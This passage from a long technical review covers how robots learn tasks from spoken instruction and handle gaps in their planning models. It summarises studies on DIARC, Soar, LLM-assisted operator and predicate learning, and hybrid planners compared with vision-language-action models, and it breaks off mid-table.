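The last edit matters for planning because, without the effect holding(mug1), the planner in the mug example could not have connected pick-up to hand-over, even if the robot's arm worked perfectly.

Frasca and colleagues generated 50 scripts at random and made nine random edits to each. All 450 results matched edits made by hand. This shows that the editing software works, but it does not test whether the robot understands what people say. In the robot demonstrations, the instructor used a restricted set of sentences and already knew what was in the scripts.

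In one study, 31 people watched videos of robots making mistakes, such as throwing cutlery away with leftover food. Depending on the task, 77–93% picked the right correction from a list, and 53–67% preferred to give it in ordinary language rather than through a programming language or a graphical interface. At least 90% wanted the robot to tell them if a change might affect its other behaviour.

DIARC could not reliably give that warning. An edit that changes only a script's steps overwrites the old version, even if other scripts depend on that version. Suppose the squat was part of a longer exercise in which the robot keeps its hands up. Adding the step that lowers the arms would correct the squat, but the robot would then perform the longer exercise incorrectly. The error is hard to detect unless it violates a precondition of the next step.

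### Corrections in the middle of a lesson or task

People also correct themselves as they speak. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) extended DIARC to handle these corrections. The software detects eleven expressions that often introduce a correction, such as "actually", "sorry" and "I mean". It also checks that the new sentence has a similar structure to the previous one, so that a request beginning "Wait for me to…" does not count as a correction.

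During a lesson, the main risk is that the robot stores the mistake. In one demonstration, a person teaches a robot to retrieve a block from the Alpha desk but first tells it to approach the Beta desk. The person then says, "Actually, approach the Alpha desk." A simple recorder would store three steps: approach the wrong desk, cancel, and approach the right one. DIARC removes the first two at the end of the lesson and stores this:

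```
retrieveFrom(x, y):
    approach(y)
    graspObject(x)
```

Here x is the object and y is the place, so the robot can also use the script to fetch something from the Beta desk.

If someone corrects an instruction while the robot is driving to a desk, the robot stops and works out which part to replace. "Actually, use the Beta desk" names a location, so the robot replaces the requested location with the Beta desk and keeps the block the same.

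A correction is harder to handle once the robot has changed something. In another demonstration, a robot arm is assembling a meal of soda, fries and chicken and has already put the soda on the plate. The person then asks for a different meal of peaches, cereal and milk. DIARC compares the current state with the new goal and finds that on(plate, soda) conflicts with it. It gives a planner the goal not(on(plate, soda)), and the robot takes the soda off the plate before starting on the new meal. This method works only if the robot can undo what it has done, so it would not help if Ana asked for black coffee after the robot had added milk.

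To test whether people interpret corrections as DIARC does, Thierauf and colleagues asked 30 people to respond to written instructions by clicking on pictures. They gave the same instructions to DIARC in a simulation without cameras or motors. The participants' choices matched DIARC's in 997 of 1,080 cases (92%). Some of the instructions contained no correction, so this figure slightly overstates agreement on corrections. Agreement was lowest, at 79%, for relative movements such as "Move down" followed by "Move up instead".

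DIARC can also substitute the right word and still get the action wrong. If someone says "use the hammer on the screw" and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the robot has to turn the tool instead of striking with it. Thierauf and colleagues did not solve this problem or determine what a robot should store when a correction during a lesson forces it to undo an action.

### Learning goals in Soar

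The Soar researchers call their approach interactive task learning, in which a robot learns new tasks from a person through conversation and other natural interaction. Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction*, contrast it with the older practice of demonstrating a movement that the robot learns to generalise. In interactive learning, the robot also asks questions and tries out the task, so the teacher can correct a misunderstanding straight away.

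A Soar agent, the software that controls the robot, learns to tidy a kitchen by asking a person what the goal is for each object. The person might answer that an empty bottle belongs in the recycling bin. The agent then simulates short sequences of actions, then longer ones, until one reaches the goal. If no sequence within a length limit works, it asks the person for the next step. Soar turns a successful search into rules about which action to take in which situation. For example, an agent that has learned to put a plate in the dishwasher can do the same with a fork without searching again.

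A goal is useful in more situations than a fixed list of steps. If someone has already opened the dishwasher, the goal for the plate is the same but the steps are different. An earlier version of the agent learned more than 60 games and puzzles, and researchers have run it on four physical robots. The main drawback is that the person has to talk a lot.

Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, measured how much a language model could reduce the effort of teaching a robot through instructions. Their simulated robot had to put away 30 kitchen objects and close five doors or drawers. When a person supplied every goal and step, the lesson took 757 words. Letting the robot search for the steps reduced this to 603. When GPT-3 also suggested goals, the total fell to 360 words, including 43 yes-or-no answers, and the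 robot still learned the whole task.

Without a person to check GPT-3's goals, the robot completed only 54% of the task. GPT-3 suggested putting empty bottles in the fridge, for instance, and closing a bin that had no lid. In this kitchen, it was much better at suggesting actions than at deciding where things should go, and 96% of its first suggestions for actions were correct.

### Checking a language model's suggestions

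Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, then had the agent check suggestions before showing them to anyone. Their method, STARS, works as follows for each new object:

1. The agent asks GPT-3 for a range of likely goals.
2. It simulates what would happen if it used each one. It checks whether it can parse the sentence, whether it can see every object mentioned, and whether it can do what the goal requires.
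3. If a suggestion fails, the agent tells GPT-3 why and asks again. For example, it might reply, "No. Cannot see a cabinet."
4. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the suggestions that pass.
5. The agent asks the person whether this goal is right. If the person rejects every suggestion, the agent asks for a description of the goal.

The person still confirms each new goal, but usually with one word. The researchers compared STARS with a simpler method that prompted GPT-3 with examples and did not check its replies. All three tasks took place in simulation.

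| | Tidy kitchen | Store groceries | Organise office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the scene | 35 | 15 | 12 |
| Completed with no one checking goals, simple prompts | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Completed with no one checking goals, STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Completed with a person checking, either method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Words from the person when checking, simple prompts | 403 | 92 | 184 |
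| Words from the person when checking, STARS | 127 | 44 | 60 |

The robot could not have acted on 58% of GPT-3's suggestions in the grocery task, over 70% in the kitchen task and 85% in the office task. In the kitchen task, the checks about tripled the amount of text the agent exchanged with the language models. But when the person later said "tidy kitchen" again, the robot completed the task without further help from the person or a language model. It did the same for the other two tasks.

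The robot scored low in the kitchen because it could not tell clean dishes from dirty ones. This is relevant to Ana's mugs because, without that distinction, the robot could not determine that a mug on the table should go in the dishwasher. When the researchers told GPT-4 to treat dishes on the table or counter as dirty, completion without a person rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Newer language models would probably produce fewer unusable suggestions than GPT-3 did, so the checks might now save less effort. But even a perfect language model can't reliably predict whether a particular family keeps its cereal in the cupboard or the pantry. In the kitchen task, every goal the robot used under STARS was at least reasonable, and most of the remaining errors involved context or preference.

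### A kitchen assistant that is mostly still a plan

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system, a robotic private chef that learns a household's routines over months or years. A Soar agent would control the robot, remember past events and decide when to ask for help. A language model would translate everyday speech into simple sentences or symbols, supply common knowledge, and turn the agent's symbols back into speech.

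They did not build this system. They typed three small tests into ChatGPT by hand, with no robot or Soar agent connected:

- They described a simulated kitchen and asked which cabinet or drawer a phrase such as "the drawer next to the fridge" meant. ChatGPT gave the right answer in 55 of 80 cases, covering ten phrases and eight versions of the prompt.
- They asked where to store a dozen household items. Most of the answers were sensible, but ChatGPT put potatoes in the fridge and classed a house plant as perishable food.
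- They asked for a scrambled-egg recipe in simple commands. On the third attempt, ChatGPT produced 28 short commands that mostly suited the planned agent.

These tests show that a language model can do some of the jobs in the design, but they don't show that the whole system would work. Because the results on cabinets were weak, Lindes and Skiker suggested that the language model instead translate a phrase into logical operations, which the Soar agent would use to find the object.

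### Instructions compared with demonstrations

Once a robot has basic skills, spoken instruction can teach it to combine them into a new task with very little data. The squat took six sentences to teach, using movements that someone had already programmed. According to Kirk and colleagues, SayCan's low-level skills required more than 68,000 remote-controlled demonstrations and human-rated simulations. The two figures are not quite comparable, because SayCan's data taught its robot how to move.

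Either method can generalise well or badly. The script for fetching a block works with any desk the robot knows, and Soar's goals work from many starting positions, but the lesson about the orange handle works for only one knife. Demonstrations are better for teaching things that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to stir or how far to tilt a jug. A network trained on enough demonstrations can adjust its movements to objects it has not seen before.

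Instruction has its clearest advantage when someone wants to check or change what the robot has learned. A DIARC robot can describe its squat script aloud, and a person who spots a missing step can add it with one sentence. Frasca and colleagues point out that a network's skills share weights, so changing one skill can affect others. Engineers can improve a network with more training, but they must then test it to find out what else changed. Scripts that share parts can have the same problem, as the squat example showed, but a person can read them and see where they overlap.

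### Can a robot learn anything really new this way?

The common objection that the robot never learns a new action is correct for the lessons described here, because everything a person teaches it has to consist of actions it already has. Scheutz and colleagues state that what a robot can learn depends on its language, its senses and the movements it can make. Soar's use of goals does not avoid this limit either, because the agent searches only among actions it knows.

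For the scrambled-egg recipe, Lindes and Skiker gave ChatGPT a list of allowed commands that included "crack" and "stir". ChatGPT used them correctly, but the robot would still have to learn some other way how to crack an egg and how to recognise that butter has melted. The list had no command for sprinkling, so ChatGPT wrote "Put down salt in bowl." A robot that followed this literally might leave the salt shaker in the eggs.

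The limit matters less if the robot starts with many flexible skills. People can teach it a very large number of tasks using a few dozen actions that each apply to many objects, and much of what Ana wants done is fetching, opening, pouring and putting things away. The approach fails when a task needs a movement or distinction the robot can't make. For example, hearing the word "dirty" in an instruction won't teach a robot to recognize a dirty mug.

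The overview of DIARC by Scheutz and colleagues describes the architecture as able to learn new primitive actions from verbal descriptions alone. The squat and knife demonstrations do not test this, because both combine abilities the robots already had. The overview also lists norms among the things people can teach by instruction.

Engineers can extend the set of basic actions by other means, including training on demonstrations. The knife demonstration already combined a neural network, which chose where to grasp, with spoken instructions about which part of the knife to hold. Similarly, a network trained to crack eggs could become a basic action, which Ana could then include in a recipe. Some robots can also discover a missing action by trial and error, usually after something in their surroundings blocks a plan.

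## What does the robot do when it meets something its model leaves out?

Suppose Ana's robot can make coffee with a pod from the counter, and one morning Ben puts the pods in a new set of drawers. The drawers are a novelty, which *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) defines as something whose workings the robot cannot derive from its existing knowledge or past experience. A novelty may involve new objects, predicates, states or actions.

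Ana could teach the robot about drawers by instruction, but only if she is at home and the robot already has suitable movements. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a robot to fill the gap itself.

### Why the planner finds no plan

The goal is to have the pod in the machine's pod holder. The operator that achieves this requires the gripper to be holding the pod. The only operator that gets a pod into the gripper picks it up from a surface and requires on(pod1, counter), which is now false. The robot could make it true by putting the pod down on the counter, but it would have to be holding the pod first. The planner runs out of sequences to try and returns no plan. This result is correct given the model, even though a person could get the pod in seconds.

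*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020) calls a task solvable if some series of movements achieves the goal, and plannable if the planner can find a sequence of operators that achieves it. The task with the pod in the drawer is solvable but not plannable. To make it plannable, the robot needs at least one new operator and a skill that carries it out.

Some novelties cause trouble only when the robot carries out its plan. If a familiar drawer has started to stick, the planner still finds a plan, but the step that opens the drawer fails. The robot can detect this by checking whether the operator's effects have come true.

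### Exploring until planning works again

The earlier remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In SPOTTER's main test, a simulated agent on a grid had to unlock a door with a ball lying in front of it. The agent's operators referred to objects and ignored their exact positions, so no combination of them could safely move the ball out of the way. SPOTTER dealt with this in four steps:

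1. When the planner found no plan, the agent made small random movements, such as turning, stepping forward or picking something up.
2. After each movement, the planner tried again. Once the agent had happened to move the ball aside, the planner found a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.
3. The software worked backwards through this plan to find the facts it depended on, including an empty hand and an unblocked door. These became the effects of a new operator.
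4. A learner practised bringing about those facts. The conditions from which it succeeded consistently became the operator's preconditions.

The agent then used the new operator, without further learning, in another task where it had to reach a square beyond the door. Sarathy and colleagues gave it 20,000 attempts at the ball puzzle, while agents that used only reinforcement learning needed 800,000 to 1 million attempts to settle on a solution. But the skill was narrow and would have failed if the door had been one cell higher.

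RAPid-Learn handles plans that fail partway through. Goel and colleagues tested it in a Minecraft-like grid world, where the agent had to make a pogo stick. In one scenario, trees could no longer be cut without an axe. In another, the crafting table was on fire. When a planned action failed, the agent explored until it reached a state from which the planner could finish the task. It earned 1,000 points for reaching such a state and lost 1 point for each ordinary step. It lost 350 points if it got past the obstacle but made the goal unreachable, for example by wasting materials.

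Exploration favoured new actions and the operator that had failed, and sometimes began beside a new object. In each of five scenarios, the best version of RAPid-Learn succeeded 95–99% of the time after learning. Every version adapted within about 37,000 steps on average. Two methods that retrained an existing network took between 69,000 and 808,000 steps in four scenarios and never learned the fifth. RAPid-Learn's weakness is that it stores only a substitute skill to run when the old operator fails. It does not write a new operator, so the planner cannot use the skill in other combinations.

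In 2024, Goel and colleagues published a broader cognitive architecture for handling novelties in open worlds. Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, identify a weakness it shares with SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn: the agent has to find, by chance, a state from which planning works. This is feasible on a grid with a handful of possible moves, but a robot arm can move in countless ways, and random movements will almost never open a drawer and take out a pod.

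### Guessing which operator is missing

Lu and colleagues use a language model to guess the missing operator before the robot starts practising. This is promising for everyday objects because the model's training text contains so much about them. The pod in the drawer is the hardest of their four test cases, and the method works like this:

1. The software gives the language model, OpenAI's o3, the current state, the goal, the new object and the existing operators. It asks for one missing operator that the robot could carry out right now.
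2. It asks five times and keeps the most common answer, in this case open-drawer.
3. The software fills in the preconditions by copying the current facts about the objects involved. The language model then lists the effects, in the order in which they should happen.
4. The software replaces specific names with variables, so that an operator for drawer1 applies to any drawer.
5. The planner searches ahead to see whether it can now reach the goal.

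In simplified form, the new operator looks like this:

```
(:action open-drawer
  :parameters (?d - drawer ?g - gripper)
  :precondition (and (not (open ?d))
                     (not (grasped ?d ?g)))
  :effect (and (grasped ?d ?g)
               (open ?d)))
```

The order of the effects matters here because each one later becomes a sub-goal in training, whereas in ordinary PDDL all the effects of an action become true together and their order has no meaning. The copied preconditions can also make an operator narrower than necessary. For example, this operator, read literally, does not apply if the gripper is already on the handle.

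With open-drawer added, the planner still finds no plan, because the robot has no operator for taking something out of a drawer. The software then computes which states the robot could reach with its current operators and asks the language model the same question for those states. For a state in which the drawer is open, the model proposes pick-up-from-drawer. The planner can now find a complete plan: open the pod holder, open the drawer, pick up the pod and place it in the holder, with some other steps in between.

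This search also filters out some bad suggestions, because an operator that does not help the robot reach the goal will not produce a plan. But the planner treats the stated effects as correct, so a physically impossible suggestion can still produce a plan. The problem will then appear only when the robot tries to learn the skill.

### Training the arm with staged rewards

The robot carries out the plan until it reaches open-drawer, for which it has no skill. A second language model, o4-mini, then writes three candidate reward functions. Each is a short program that scores progress towards a sub-goal from −1 to 1. For grasping the handle, the program measures how much closer the gripper has moved to the handle since the last time step. For opening the drawer, it measures how much further the handle has moved from the cabinet.

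The rewards grow tenfold with each sub-goal. If *i* is the first sub-goal that the robot has not yet reached and *p* is its measured progress towards it, the reward at each step is

*r* = (10¹ + … + 10ⁱ⁻¹) + 10ⁱ⁻¹ × *p*

The sum in brackets is the bonus for the sub-goals already reached, and it is zero when *i* = 1. Training for this operator has two stages, and reaching the second sub-goal earns no reward until the second stage.

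| State of the robot and drawer | Reward in stage 1 (grasping) | Reward in stage 2 (opening) |
|---|---|---|
| Handle not grasped | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Handle grasped, drawer not yet open | 10 | 0 to 20 |
| Handle grasped, drawer open | 10 | 110 |

The programs measure change, so the arm loses as many points by moving away from the handle as it gains by moving towards it. It cannot collect points by hovering nearby. It also gets no bonus for an open drawer unless it is holding the handle.

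A separate learner trains on each candidate reward function. Every 200,000 steps, the software removes the learner with the lowest success rate. It keeps the best code for grasping, combines it with three new candidates for opening, and starts another round. A language model can easily write a reward function that crashes or encourages the wrong movement, so using several candidates reduces the risk of wasting a whole training run.

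### How well it worked

Lu and colleagues ran the search for missing operators ten times in each of four simulated scenes. For comparison, they ran ten reinforcement learners that explored for up to 1 million steps, as in the older approach.

| Scene and novelty | Runs in which the language model and planner found the missing operators | Runs in which exploration succeeded | Time with the language model |
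|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: a lid on the pot | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 75 seconds |
| Assembly: a nut on an unfamiliar peg | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 121 seconds |
| Coffee: the pod in an open box | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 45 seconds |
| Coffee: the pod in a closed drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 682 seconds |

Exploration worked in the kitchen because a random push can knock a lid off a pot. It failed in the other scenes, even after more than seven hours. The drawer was also the hardest case for the language model, probably because the model had to propose two operators in the right order.

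The researchers then compared their staged rewards with two simpler schemes. One gave bonuses for reaching sub-goals but no credit for progress towards them, and the other gave a single reward when the whole operator was complete. The table shows how often the trained skill succeeded, averaged over ten training runs.

| Learned operator | Staged rewards with progress | Sub-goal bonuses only | Single reward at the end |
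|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lid off the pot | 99% | 58% | 0% |
| Take the nut off the peg | 89% | 13% | 0% |
| Take the pod out of the box | 100% | 7% | 14% |
| Open the drawer | 99% | 0% | 10% |
| Take the pod out of the drawer | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The two tables measure separate stages, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often the robot finished making coffee. If failures at each stage are independent, the robot would get the pod out of the drawer in about 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 69% of attempts. A stronger language model than the 2025 ones used in the study might raise the 0.7.

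All the experiments took place in simulation, where an arm can practise for hundreds of thousands of steps without breaking anything. For a real kitchen, the researchers suggest building a simulated copy of the scene, training there and transferring the skill to the physical robot. They have not yet tried this or tested several novelties at once. The robot's existing norms also may not cover a new operator.

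The simulator also told the robot which predicates were true. On a real robot, a network would have to judge from camera images whether the gripper was holding the handle. In an example from *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model concludes that a robot is holding a book when its gripper is empty and a radio stands behind it. The proposed remedy is to keep a probability for each predicate and make a plan that is likely to work whichever way the uncertain facts turn out.

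The software in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) instead asks a vision-language model the same yes-or-no question about an image in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. A misleading camera angle could still produce five identical wrong answers, so when the answers agree, the software also asks whether the view is good enough and looks for a better one if it is not.

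### Revising rules that turn out to be wrong

Sometimes the robot has an operator for the situation, but the operator's preconditions are wrong. A rule such as "the robot can pick up an object if its hand is empty" may work for cups but fail for a large box. *NESYC* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns such rules from experience and revises them after failures.

The system, NeSyC, first has a language model translate the robot's experiences into a common form: the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. It labels each one according to whether the action worked. The language model then proposes general rules about when actions are possible and what they change. A solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming, tests each set of rules against the examples and scores it:

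score = share of successful actions that the rules allow − share of failed actions that the rules allow

For example, the rule about an empty hand might allow all the successful grasps but also 60% of the failed ones, for a score of 0.4. With an added condition about the object's size, the rule might allow 95% of the successful grasps and only 10% of the failed ones, for a score of 0.85. The language model receives feedback on the best rules so far and tries to improve them.

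The same solver uses the finished rules to plan. If an action fails, the system adds the failure to its examples and revises the rules, giving more weight to examples from the current surroundings. The robot can therefore adjust to a kitchen that differs from the one where it learned.

Choi and colleagues tested NeSyC with GPT-4o on four simulated benchmarks, three involving household tasks or robot manipulation and one based on Minecraft. Each benchmark ranged from a stable version, in which objects and rules stayed the same, to a highly changeable one, in which object states, goals and the preconditions of actions could all change without warning. They compared NeSyC with CLMASP, which combines a language model with fixed rules written by experts, and AutoGen, in which several language-model agents work together. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

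| Benchmark and conditions | NeSyC | Fixed expert rules | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household), stable | 82.9% | 88.5% | 58.5% |
| ALFWorld, most changeable | 70.7% | 23.8% | 30.9% |
| VirtualHome (household), stable | 82.3% | 76.4% | 44.3% |
| VirtualHome, most changeable | 77.5% | 0% | 18.9% |
| Minecraft, stable | 92.2% | 94.4% | 51.1% |
| Minecraft, most changeable | 87.8% | 48.9% | 25.6% |
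| RLBench (robot arm), stable | 85.5% | 94.5% | 43.3% |
| RLBench, most changeable | 79.0% | 0% | 21.7% |

Expert rules did better than NeSyC on three of the four benchmarks while conditions were stable, but their performance dropped sharply when conditions changed. This is the main practical risk of a hand-written model. The system could not correct its fixed rules, so it could keep producing plans that no longer worked.

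Learned rules were also less sensitive to bad data. When some of the ALFWorld experiences had the wrong label, NeSyC still completed 90.9% of tasks, the same as with correct labels. The system with fixed expert rules fell from 97.0% to 69.7% when its knowledge contained comparable errors.

The language model and the solver both contributed to NeSyC's success. When GPT-4o, given a simple prompt, planned in place of the solver, success on ALFWorld fell from 82.9% to 48.8% in stable conditions and from 70.7% to 17.1% in the most changeable ones. A more careful prompt that had GPT-4o reason in symbols raised these figures to 71.5% and 27.6%. More recent models plan much better than GPT-4o, so the solver's advantage in stable conditions may since have narrowed. Revision depended on a capable language model. It raised the success rate from 64.2% to 90.2% with GPT-4o but lowered it slightly with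 the small model Llama-3-8B.

The test on a physical robot was much smaller. The robot had to tidy a desk that held unfamiliar blocks from a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When a language model reported only whether each action had worked, the robot completed 11.1% of tasks in changing conditions. When the model also rewrote its observations to reflect what had happened, success rose to 44.4%, not far below the 55.6% achieved when a person did the same job. Having the language model write corrected examples as well reduced success to 33.3%, whereas a person's corrections raised it to 66.7%. All these percentages are ninths, so each may come from as few as nine trials.

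### When the robot lacks the right predicate

Lu and colleagues assume that the robot's existing predicates can describe any missing operator. The drawer fits this assumption because the robot can already detect whether a container is open. In a harder case from RAPid-Learn's tests, the agent had to stand one block away from a tree and place a tap beside it to collect rubber, but its model had no predicate for being one block away. The agent learned movements that ended in the right place, but the planner still had no symbol for that position, so it could not use that position in another plan.

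Child locks would cause the same difficulty in Ana's kitchen. Suppose the top drawer opens when the robot pulls it, but the second stays shut. The robot described both situations the same way before pulling, with the drawer closed and the gripper empty. No rule that uses only those predicates can predict the different results. The robot needs a new predicate, such as locked(?d), and a way to detect when it is true.

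*SkillWrapper* (2025) uses this kind of contradiction to trigger a search for a new predicate. The system starts without any predicates or operators and tries out its skills. When a skill succeeds once and fails once from states that its model represents identically, the system prompts a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, for a predicate that distinguishes the two cases. It then learns trial operators that use the suggested predicate and scores the predicate's usefulness before adopting it.

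Proposed distinctions need to be tested for usefulness because a foundation model can suggest many that are true but irrelevant, such as the colour of the drawers. *ExoPredicator* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro propose candidates and keeps those that help a planner find, with less computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026) applies a similar test to predicates learned from a robot's failures. It counts how many states the planner has to examine and checks whether the resulting operators can reproduce the skill sequences in the robot's data.

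Detecting a predicate can be harder than naming it. A language model can suggest locked(?d) immediately, but the robot may not be able to see the lock from outside. A robot can instead learn predicates from its own data, which ties them to what it can sense. *STRIPS-WM* (2026) learns a set of true-or-false features from images, along with the operators that change them, then searches for the shortest plan. Features learned this way may not match any concept a person would name, which can make the model harder to read and correct.

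*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a foundation model's suggestions with learning from demonstrations. A language model proposes how each action should change a predicate, and a neural network learns to recognise a predicate that behaves that way in the data. In tests on five simulated and two physical robot domains, the system achieved two to four times the success rates of methods that relied only on a foundation model's suggestions. It learned three to four times faster than methods that relied only on demonstrations.

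Even with the right predicate, the robot may not be able to carry out the new action. *TANDEM* (2026) uses a vision-language model to invent predicates such as IsOpen(x) and the operators that change them. When the plan reaches one of these operators, a person performs the step by remote control, and the vision-language model checks from an image whether it worked, for example whether a box is now open. These demonstrations can then be used to train a vision-language-action model (VLA). A person only has to demonstrate the steps that the robot cannot yet do.

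In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), the robot's model may lack an object, a predicate, an effect of an action, or several of these at once. The robot hypothesizes what is missing, makes a plan that relies on those hypotheses, and updates them from what it observes. For example, it could guess that the second drawer has a catch under the handle, plan to press it, and drop the idea if nothing moves.

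Some useful predicates describe the past. *PDDL-ART* (2026) gives the example of a robot changing the oil in an engine. The cap is fastened at the start and must be fastened again at the end, so if the goal is only that the cap is fastened, an empty plan achieves it. The robot needs a predicate such as IsOpenedOnce(cap), but a photograph of the finished engine doesn't show whether that predicate is true. The experiments therefore also test whether a vision-language model can tell which predicates are visible in an image.

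## Do hybrid robots complete tasks more reliably than end-to-end models?

In several direct comparisons, hybrids have completed more long, rule-governed tasks than networks that choose every action themselves. Most of those comparisons took place in simulation, often with small or older networks. In late 2026, a much larger general-purpose model did very well on a set of simulated robot tasks without a symbolic planner, so the hybrids' advantage may be shrinking.

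Longer tasks fail more often because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, completes a 5-step task in about 77% of attempts but a 20-step task in only about 36%. Emptying a dishwasher can easily take more than 20 steps.

### A direct comparison on the Towers of Hanoi

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared a hybrid with π0, an open VLA, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. A simulated arm moved blocks between three platforms. Three blocks take at least seven moves, and four take at least 15.

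They tested three systems:

- **End-to-end VLA.** The researchers fine-tuned π0 on 300 recorded episodes, half of which were complete three-block games. Its only instruction was "Play Towers of Hanoi".
- **Planner-guided VLA.** They fine-tuned a second copy of π0 to follow short commands, such as picking up the red block. In the tests it received the commands of a shortest solution one by one, and each new command came only after it had completed the last.
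- **Hybrid.** A classical planner found the moves, an object detector located the blocks, and small networks carried out each move. The training data were 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, with no complete game.

| | Hybrid | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (not in the training data) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
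| Training time | 34 minutes | about 40 hours | about 40 hours |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Training the hybrid took about 0.25 kWh, while fine-tuning the end-to-end VLA took 19 kWh. The VLA figure excludes the energy used for π0's original training, though that training also serves many other tasks.

### Did planning or movement fail?

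The planner-guided version of the VLA had a perfect plan and only had to carry it out, but it never finished a game. With three blocks, it completed 24% of the steps on average. This version failed at execution, so poor planning alone does not explain why the VLA lost.

The results for single moves suggest that the end-to-end VLA had the same problem. If it succeeds at 87% of moves and each move is independent, it should complete seven in a row in 0.87⁷ = 38% of attempts, which is close to the 34% observed. This calculation is rough, because the VLA usually finished the game if it got past the first few steps. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of its failures to imprecise movement. After missing a block, it often tried again and missed again.

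The planner-guided VLA showed a different weakness in the four-block game. The correct first move puts the smallest block on the middle platform, whereas with three blocks it goes on the right. The VLA received the correct command but still moved toward the right-hand platform, and it completed this step only when it happened to drop the block on the way. It had apparently memorised a movement instead of following the command, and a planner cannot fix that by issuing correct commands.

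The poor result surprised Duggan and colleagues, because π0's developers had found that breaking tasks into smaller commands helped. Duggan and colleagues suggest that each command covered too many colours and positions for the network to learn precise movements, and that the end-to-end version partly memorised the three-block game. The 0% success rate is therefore better evidence about this fine-tuned copy of π0 than about planner-guided VLAs in general.

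Duggan and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose model could do the planning. GPT-5 received the rules and pictures of the start and goal, and produced a shortest plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid plan in the rest. Each plan took about a minute. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. The team concludes that such models are unreliable planners, but a simple program could check GPT-5's plans against the rules and request another when one fails.

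### How the hybrid learns operators from a few demonstrations

Nobody wrote the hybrid's operators by hand. It learned them with a method from Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, which works as follows:

1. A demonstrator performs one short skill at a time, such as moving a block. The software saves a picture of the scene before and after.
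2. A person labels the skill and points out when two pictures show the same situation. The software builds a graph in which each situation is a point and each demonstrated skill is an arrow between points.
3. A solver for answer set programming, the kind of logic program that NeSyC used to test its rules, looks for the simplest set of predicates and operators that would produce the same graph. The software writes them in PDDL.
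4. For each operator, the software works out which objects change. The controller for that operator receives data only about those objects, with their positions measured from the gripper.
5. The software divides each skill into stages, such as reaching, grasping and releasing, and trains a small network for each stage. These networks are diffusion policies, which learn by adding random noise to the demonstrated movements and then removing it.

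Step 4 helps explain why the method needs so little data. Once the controller has learned to move one block, the other blocks cannot affect what it does, and moving a block that starts further to the left is almost the same problem.

Lorang and colleagues' hybrid system stacked blocks with nearly 100% success in simulation after five demonstrations. Three purely neural methods never solved the Towers of Hanoi, even after training on 500 complete games. When the hybrid system failed at long tasks, the cause was always a skill that did not have its expected effect.

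The person who matches the pictures doesn't need to know PDDL but does need to be thorough. The solver treats the graph as complete and correct, so if nobody demonstrates a legal move, the system could learn that the move is impossible. Lorang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the solver still worked well when arrows were missing or incorrect. They have not yet tried the method with human demonstrations on a physical robot.

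### How much does the puzzle favour the planner?

The Towers of Hanoi suits a planner almost perfectly because it has few objects, exact rules that never change, and a goal that is easy to write down. Folding a towel is nearly the opposite, since the plan is trivial and the movements are hard. The puzzle also doesn't test how a robot recovers from novelty.

The hybrid also had information that the VLA lacked. Its training data listed which transitions between stacking moves were possible, and the solver could work out the rule about block sizes from these. The VLA had to infer the rule from recordings. This makes the comparison less even, but being able to give hybrids such information directly is a real advantage for engineers.

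The test also involved only one VLA, and its fine-tuning had a flaw. The standard training script applied a conversion meant for absolute positions, but the recorded movements were already relative. Duggan and colleagues kept the conversion to match the published software. They report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern, but they give no corrected scores, so 34% may be somewhat too low.

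### Household tasks

Albinhassan and colleagues tested a hybrid on tasks closer to those in Ana's kitchen. A vision-language model first explores the rooms, opens containers and records only the facts that the task requires, such as inside(apple, fridge). The software accepts a fact about an object's location only if several views or a physical test, such as picking the object up, support it.

A language model then writes the plan under two controls. Constrained decoding updates the set of allowed outputs after every action, so the model can only write actions whose preconditions hold at that point in the plan. Monte Carlo tree search explores many possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. It judges continuations partly by estimating how far they leave the robot from its goal.

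The researchers compared this system with models that looked at the current camera image and chose one action at a time. They used 200 household tasks in VirtualHome and 134 in ALFWorld.

| Model | VirtualHome, hybrid | VirtualHome, model alone | ALFWorld, hybrid | ALFWorld, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
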